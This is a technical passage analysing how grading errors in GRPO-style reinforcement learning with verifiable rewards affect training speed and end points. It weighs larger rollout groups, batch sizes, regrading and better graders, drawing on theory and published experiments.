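J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. After GRPO's normalisation, the expected advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If w is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case w changes at the rate

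dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

As long as J is positive, w keeps falling towards zero. If J is zero, w does not systematically rise or fall, and if J is negative, the policy learns to answer wrongly.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a grader with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many updates as a perfect one. Their equation implies a growing delay as the policy improves. The table gives the slowdown relative to exact rewards when false passes and false fails are equally common:

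| Share of correct rollouts | 10% errors (J = 0.8) | 30% errors (J = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 3.9 times |
| 99% | 3.9 times | 11.6 times |

With exact rewards, σ shrinks as nearly all the rollouts become correct, but false fails keep it from shrinking. A policy trained with false fails can therefore be heading for the same end point as one trained on exact rewards and still be far from it when the budget runs out.

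The equation describes the policy's average movement and does not include the group size G. A larger group only reduces the random fluctuation around that average, which scales as 1/√G. In this theory, a team can make up for a noisy grader by running more updates, or by taking larger steps if a larger group makes the updates steady enough.

El Mansouri and colleagues reach the lower end point described earlier because they include the penalty for leaving the starting model. Rad and colleagues leave it out of their main result, and when they add it later in the paper, their end point also depends on J. So the two theories agree once they share this assumption. In El Mansouri and colleagues' version, a prompt with starting success rate p₀ ends at a success rate p that satisfies

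p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(J/(βσ))

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a prompt that the policy first solves 20% of the time. With β = 1, the formula gives a final success rate of 68% for exact rewards, 55% for 10% errors and 36% for 30% errors. With β = 0.1, all three are above 99.9%. The lower end point is real, but with a weak penalty it is too small to notice. The formula treats each prompt separately, though, while a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them.

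### What training runs show about the end point

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They set the penalty to zero, used groups of 8 and averaged five runs per setting. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training, and after 1,410 updates it solved:

| J | False passes | False fails | Accuracy | Share of the gain from exact rewards |
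|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | none |

The sign of J predicts the direction of learning well. But the runs with a positive J did not reach the same accuracy, and Rad and colleagues say the runs stopped too early to establish the end point. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looked for the end point with real errors, using test suites that let some wrong programs pass. The share of false passes fell in one model family, as the theory predicts, but stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued to twice the original length.

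The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 when all the errors are false fails and 0.68 when they are all false passes. False passes therefore slow learning more than false fails do until accuracy reaches 50%, after which the order reverses. Which error to fix first depends on how hard the prompts are for the policy.

J does not capture everything that affects training with a noisy grader. El Mansouri and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train several models on mathematics with 30% false passes and 40% false fails. Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6%, almost the same as its 52.8% with exact rewards, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%.

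The average error rate is an even worse guide when errors depend on the answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that accepted wrong numbers within a range around the true answer, then halved the range and moved it entirely to one side of the true answer. Training went worse, particularly for OLMo models, apparently because the checker now rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false passes.

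### The closest direct test

Rad and colleagues kept the group size at 8. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, varied both the group size and the error rate. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and randomly flipped verdicts from an exact checker. The false-pass and false-fail rates each ranged from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points, and groups had 8, 16 or 32 rollouts. They ran each of the 108 combinations once per model, for one pass through the data.

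Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that larger groups raised accuracy at every error rate, but the accuracy gap between noisy and exact rewards remained at each group size. They conclude that compute cannot replace a good verifier. In a curve fitted to the 1.5B model's final accuracy, doubling the group size added about 3.4 percentage points.

The penalty is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, because El Mansouri and colleagues' formula predicts almost no difference in the end point at the strength used, 0.01. Slow learning is a more plausible explanation. Mitsuhashi and colleagues chose a single pass through the data because rewards in preliminary runs levelled off well before the end of the pass. But with groups of 4 and 64, their noisier runs took many more steps to approach their final accuracy.

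Larger groups also help the policy trained with exact rewards, so a gap at equal group size doesn't settle whether more rollouts can make up for grading errors. It is more useful to compare a noisy grader with an exact one that gets fewer rollouts. An appendix includes such comparisons for groups of 4 to 64 rollouts, with equal rates of false passes and false fails. The 1.5B model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% errors than with 4 rollouts and no errors. The same was true of the 0.5B model even with 40% errors.

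These errors were drawn at random, so regrading would have reduced them, at best producing exact verdicts. But four rollouts with exact verdicts still did worse than 64 rollouts graded once, so if the single runs are representative, no amount of regrading would have closed the gap. This is good evidence against regrading very small groups, but weaker evidence about whether a team that already samples 16 rollouts should grade each one three times or double the group.

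Larger groups may also help more than they did in these runs, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues used the same learning rate for all group sizes, and larger groups usually do better with a higher one.

### Why the fitted curve cannot price a second grade

A curve that relates accuracy to both error rates and group size looks like a way to price regrading against rollouts. For the 1.5B model's final accuracy, the fit is

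accuracy = 0.508 + 0.0344 log₂G + 0.565x + 0.577y − 0.936x² − 1.052y² − 1.978xy

where x is the rate of false passes and y is the rate of false fails. If both equal e, the terms that depend on errors reduce to

1.142e − 3.966e²

This is positive for any e between 0 and 0.288, so the curve predicts that an imperfect grader with an error rate below about 29% trains a better policy than a perfect grader. The predicted gain peaks at 8.2 points when the error rate is 14%, which is larger than the gain from quadrupling the group size.

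The predicted gain from grading errors probably comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Plesner and colleagues found that moderate error rates did little harm at a fixed group size, but accuracy has to collapse as verdicts approach pure chance. A parabola cannot stay flat and then drop steeply, so it rises first. Mitsuhashi and colleagues place the fitted optimum at 30% false passes and no false fails, and they advise caution about it. They also say that false fails always hurt, but with no false passes, the same fit predicts a gain from any rate of false fails up to 50%.

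The paper gives four such fits, for two models and for either the final accuracy or the best accuracy during training. They disagree about what regrading is worth. As calculated earlier, a majority vote of three reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. The last column shows the predicted effect of that improvement:

| Fit | Gain from doubling the group | Errors "help" below | Effect of cutting errors from 10% to 2.8% |
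|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, final accuracy | 3.4 points | 29% | −4.6 points |
| 1.5B, best accuracy | 2.1 points | 30% | −3.9 points |
| 0.5B, final accuracy | 6.2 points | 1% | +1.6 points |
| 0.5B, best accuracy | 3.2 points | 14% | −0.2 points |

Three of the four fits predict that more accurate verdicts would make the policy worse.

The fits agree more closely at high error rates. A vote of three reduces a 30% error rate to 21.6%, and all four fits predict that this helps a group of 16 more than doubling the group does, by 2 to 4 points. The two options use the same compute if a rollout takes as much as a grading pass, and voting uses less if a rollout takes more. This suggests that regrading is worthwhile for a very noisy grader, but the evidence is weak, because a curve that overestimates performance at moderate error rates also overestimates the gain from reaching them.

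### What larger groups buy when rewards are exact

Larger groups help a good deal, up to a point, even when rewards are exact, so averaging out grading noise can't be their only benefit. Cheng and colleagues found that the best group size rises with the budget and reaches 512 on easy problems. They tried groups of up to 2,048, but none above 512 did better at any budget.

The limit depends on how hard the problems are and how many there are. On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most 6.25% of the time, the limit came at a smaller group size, and groups of 512 ended with lower scores than smaller groups. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use many rollouts on problems the policy still cannot solve, while smaller groups leave more of the budget for updates on problems where it has begun to succeed. With 6,000 easy problems, performance kept improving up to groups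 of 512, but with 500 problems it stopped improving at 256, and the policy overfitted with larger groups.

On easy problems, larger groups mainly increased the share that the policy solved in all four of its test attempts, while on hard problems they increased the share that it solved at least once.

Larger groups could help because they make the group mean more accurate or because they provide more answers to learn from. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues generated 256 rollouts per problem, computed advantages from all of them, and then trained on a random 64. This worked about as well as ordinary groups of 64, while training on all 256 worked better. The benefit came from the additional answers, which regrading cannot provide.

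Larger groups are not always worth the extra compute. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 rollouts per problem on GSM8K. Both group sizes reached similar peak performance, but the smaller groups needed much less compute to get there, even though the policy learned more from each problem with 64 rollouts.

### Total batch size and empty groups

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the total number of rollouts in an update matters more than the number per prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. Updates with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts each produced about the same learning curve as updates with 64 prompts and 16 rollouts each. Two plans with twice as many rollouts per update also matched each other. They tested no other group sizes.

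Keeping the group size at 8, they then varied the number of prompts and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size:

| Rollouts per update | Rollouts needed to reach 77% | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 196,610 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 196,610 | 14.0 |

Each rollout contributed about the same amount to learning in batches of up to 8,192 rollouts per update. In larger batches, the policy needed 60% more rollouts to reach the same score. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without raising the learning rate had a similar effect, increasing the number of rollouts needed by 67%.

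The hours fell at first because generating many answers at once uses the hardware more efficiently. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts increased collection time by only 53%, although training time roughly doubled. When hardware has spare capacity, an extra rollout can therefore take less time than the average rollout, which lowers the cost ratio and favours sampling.

This study counts only the rollouts left after a filter discards groups with identical rewards, which partly explains why it disagrees with work that found large benefits from bigger groups. BroRL, a training method from 2025, increased the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512, and its developers credited the improvement to broader exploration. Li and colleagues instead credit it to the filter, which discards fewer of the larger groups. On a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, a group of 16 has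 a 15% chance of containing a success, while a group of 512 has a more than 99% chance. The two explanations overlap, because exploration in practice also means finding rare successes.

This benefit probably carries over poorly to noisy rubric grading. If the grader errs 10% of the time on the same problem, 84% of groups of 16 already contain both passes and fails, but only 8% of the passes go to correct answers. The filter therefore keeps most groups whether or not they contain a correct answer. Rubrics with many criteria also rarely give every rollout in a group the same score, so increasing the group size would prevent few empty groups.

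### Where the next unit of compute should go

Rubric training often uses groups of 8 or 16 rollouts, far below the sizes at which Cheng and colleagues saw saturation. In that range extra rollouts still help, and the formula for the optimal repeat count is still the best guide to whether extra grading passes would help more.

Grading noise should also raise the saturation point. By the variance formula used earlier, with a grader whose reliability is 0.5, it takes twice as many rollouts to get an update as steady as one from exact rewards. Adding rollouts could therefore still improve training with noisy rewards at a group size where it no longer would with exact ones. It is uncertain how far this holds, because saturation also depends on the number and difficulty of the prompts, which don't change with the grader.

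If larger groups stop helping because the update is already steady enough, using more compute on regrading will not help much either, since extra grading passes also work by making the update steadier.

Unlike a larger group, regrading increases the expected advantages. If half of the rollouts are correct and the grader makes 20% errors, a majority vote of three grades raises the expected advantages from 60% to 79% of their size under exact rewards. When the update is steady, however, a team could get much of the same benefit by raising the learning rate, which takes no extra compute.

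At that point, more updates or new prompts are therefore likely to help more than larger groups. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the group size based on the compute budget, using the fewest problems per update that keep training stable, and using the remaining compute for more updates. Teams with only a few hundred rubric prompts may reach saturation early and gain more from writing new ones.

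### Improving the grader first

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude instead that improving the verifier raises performance far more effectively than adding compute. Their experiments did not measure the resources needed to improve the verifier, so they cannot show that this is the better use of resources. For random errors like theirs, regrading would itself improve the verifier. The case for a better verifier is stronger when regrading repeats the same errors.

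Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict on 20% of rollouts. It is wrong every time on half of these, and its other errors are random. A majority vote over three passes reduces the total error rate to 13%, and no number of passes can bring it below 10%. A single pass with a grader that costs three times as much is more accurate for the same money if that grader errs on fewer than 13% of rollouts.

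El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K with two real reward models as graders. The model reached 64.0% accuracy with one and 52.5% with the other. The noise correction described earlier raised the lower score by 6.7 points, whereas switching to the better grader would have raised it by 11.5.

The grader with the higher J (0.59 versus 0.46) trained the worse policy. The researchers had estimated the error rates partly on correct solutions with some numbers changed. A grader that detects altered numbers may still miss the mistakes a policy makes on its own, so a team comparing graders should measure their errors on rollouts from the policy it intends to train.

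The correction may simply scale up the advantages rather than remove noise. With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, it subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by J. Subtracting the group mean cancels the constant, leaving every advantage multiplied by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for leaving the starting model, so lowering the penalty should have a similar effect. It would also explain why Llama-3.2-1B scored higher with corrected noisy rewards (71.0%) than with exact ones (65.7%).

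If J is zero or negative, neither more rollouts nor more grades will help. In Rad and colleagues' run with 60% false passes and 50% false fails, J was −0.10 and the policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. A majority vote of three would have raised the false passes to 65% and left the false fails at 50%, lowering J to −0.15.
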